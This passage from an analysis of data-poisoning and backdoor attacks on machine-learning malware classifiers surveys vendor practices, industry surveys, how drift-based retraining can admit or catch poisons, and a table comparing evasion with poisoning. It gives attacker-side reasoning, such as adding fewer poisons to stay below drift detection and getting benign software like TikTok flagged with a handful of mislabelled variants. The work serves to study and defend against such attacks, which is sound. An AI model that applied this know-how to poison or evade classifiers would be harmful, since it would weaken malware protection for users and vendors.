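Antivirus companies publish little about how they choose their training files. The most specific account is *AI under Attack* (Chistyakov and Andreev, 2019), a white paper from Kaspersky, which has an interest in looking careful. According to the paper, the company collects most of its training data itself, keeps that data private, and checks labelled files from outside feeds against its own databases. Its behavioural models can decline to classify files that look too strange, and dynamic analysis is meant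 to catch malware that static models miss. The paper gives no figures for how well these measures work.

Checking outside labels against the company's own database would make label spoofing harder, unless the database contains the same mistake, but it wouldn't expose a clean-label attack. Collecting files privately could stop either kind of attack at the first step if "collected by ourselves" excludes files that strangers uploaded. The white paper doesn't specify whether it does.

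Companies can also buy vetted goodware. AV-Comparatives' *Proactive Cyber Defense and AI Training* advertises a feed of clean files, with endorsements from the antivirus companies G Data and ESET. A company that took all its goodware from such a feed would be much harder to attack with a backdoor. But it would probably still want goodware from elsewhere, because a feed can't include every small developer's programs.

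Some evidence suggests that files resembling a target mislead commercial models. Trend Micro's *Adversarial Sample Generation* reports that some companies' classifiers had higher false alarm rates because their training data included copies of dnsapi.dll, a Windows system file, that had been modified by a malware family called PTCH_NOPLE. The copies were malicious, so their labels were right. The paper doesn't say how many copies there were or suggest that anyone meant to poison a classifier. Still, the case suggests that the fourth condition, swaying the model, can be met in real products, even by accident.

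For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Ten of the 28 said poisoning was the attack on machine learning that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack. Yet 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer lacked the tools to protect their models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more concerned about phishing and ordinary malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

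*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found that some organisations had experienced evasion or poisoning, but they seemed more worried about ordinary security threats. In a 2025 poll of 3,000 security leaders in Britain and the United States, a much higher share, 26%, said their organisation had suffered a data poisoning attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. That figure is hard to take at face value because the question covered any AI system, and if most organisations still lack the tools to recognise poisoning, many respondents may have been guessing. Neither survey gives a rate for malware classifiers.

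### Retraining lets some poisons in

Companies can't label every new file, so they often label only those that would improve the classifier most, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). One way to choose them is with a drift detector, which selects the files that look least like the existing training data.

Drift detection can help an attacker. A filter such as Isolation Forest deletes unusual files, while a drift detector selects them for retraining. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues warn in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that a detector may mistake poisoned files for ordinary drift and add them to the new training set. An obvious trigger, the kind that filters catch most easily, might then make a file more likely to be selected.

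The drift detector can also hinder the attacker later. In Yang, Lie and Papernot's experiments, analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files from a month's arrivals (6,212 files in the Windows data and 4,103 in the Android data) and block any malware they find. The attacker's malware therefore has to fool the classifier and also look ordinary enough to stay out of the 500.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack easier to detect. One of the detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from that list. CADE treats a file as drifted if its list is far from the average for every class. To reconstruct a larger number of poisoned files, the network has to give them distinct lists, and there isn't enough room for these near the benign average. It learns to put files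 with the trigger further away, where CADE is more likely to flag them.

The effect of adding more poisons depends on the size of the network. With lists of eight numbers, the average distance of triggered Windows malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisons increased from 100 to 1,000, when the attacker's own model had the same design as the target. With lists of 128 numbers, the distance stayed about the same or fell on the Windows data, but usually rose on the Android data. Adding too many poisons can therefore make an attack easier for a drift detector to catch, but a patient attacker would add fewer.

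Yudin and colleagues propose a check to distinguish poisoned files from natural drift. They add increasing amounts of random noise to a file's features and measure how much the model's malware score changes. The score should change sharply if the noise damages a trigger, and less if the file is merely unfamiliar. They tested this on network traffic and Android apps and report strong signals in preliminary results. CADE was worse at telling poisoned files from the rest.

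The test assumes that the model already has the backdoor. A clean model hasn't learned the trigger, so damaging the trigger may not change its score much. The test could therefore stop an attacker from adding more poisoned samples or using the backdoor, but it might miss the first batch of poisoned samples.

How the company retrains its model also affects how long the poisoning lasts. If it trains a new model from scratch on all its stored data, the poisoned files influence every new version until somebody removes them. If it continues training the old model on new files, the backdoor may fade. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but nobody seems to have measured this for malware classifiers.

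With a 30-day delay like EMBER2024's and monthly retraining, the attacker also has to wait one to two months before a harmless file with a trigger can affect a deployed classifier. By then the company may have changed the classifier's features or found the trigger.

### Poisoning or evasion

An attacker who only wants to get malware past a classifier may not need to poison its training data. They can instead use evasion, which means changing the malware until the trained model misclassifies it. Evasion doesn't depend on how training samples are collected, labeled and filtered, and the attacker finds out much sooner whether it works. *AI under Attack* describes how, in July 2019, researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus product by adding text from a popular game that the product trusted.

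Yang, Lie and Papernot tested both methods with the same changes to the malware, so their results show how much the poisoning added to the attack's success. They added 1,000 poisoned samples to the Windows data and 4,000 to the Android data, and the attacker designed the changes to the malware using a neural network like the company's. The table gives the share of malware that got past the classifier when no drift detector was used.

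| Data | Limit on the changes | Evasion only (%) | With poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 77.7 | 85.5 |
| Windows | 0.5 | 97.6 | 99.9 |
| Windows | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Android | 50 features | 72.1 | 87.8 |
| Android | 500 features | 98.9 | 99.98 |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes, and it added almost nothing when larger changes were allowed. When the attacker designed the changes on a small autoencoder instead, poisoning the Windows data lowered the success rate, for example from 92.5% to 84.7% at a limit of 0.5. These experiments changed only rows of features, so real malware might be harder to disguise. But an attacker whose disguise already works four times out of five has little reason to spend months poisoning a training set to improve it.

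Some backdoors depend on the poison. Nguyen and colleagues tested an Android backdoor whose trigger almost never fooled an unpoisoned network. An attacker might also prefer a backdoor because it can hide many later pieces of malware, while evasion may need new work whenever the classifier changes.

Unlike evasion, poisoning can make a product block someone else's program without changing the copy that customers install, or miss malware that the attacker can't or won't change. Getting a program blocked looks more practical, since altered goodware already gets false malware labels on VirusTotal. In *Trust Under Siege*, five mislabelled variants made most of the classifiers label TikTok as malware. If a similar number works on a commercial training set, an attacker could upload the files over several months, and ordinary checks would probably miss them.

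A defender can at least protect the most important targets. Shapira and colleagues keep a few samples from every malware family and compare the model's scores on them before and after each retraining. They report that this caught up to 99.23% of attacks on whole families but didn't work for attacks on single files. A company could run the same comparison on a collection of well-known programs and would notice if a new model flagged TikTok. Its collection probably wouldn't include calendar.exe, and because that program has few customers to complain, the false alarm could last until the developer noticed it.
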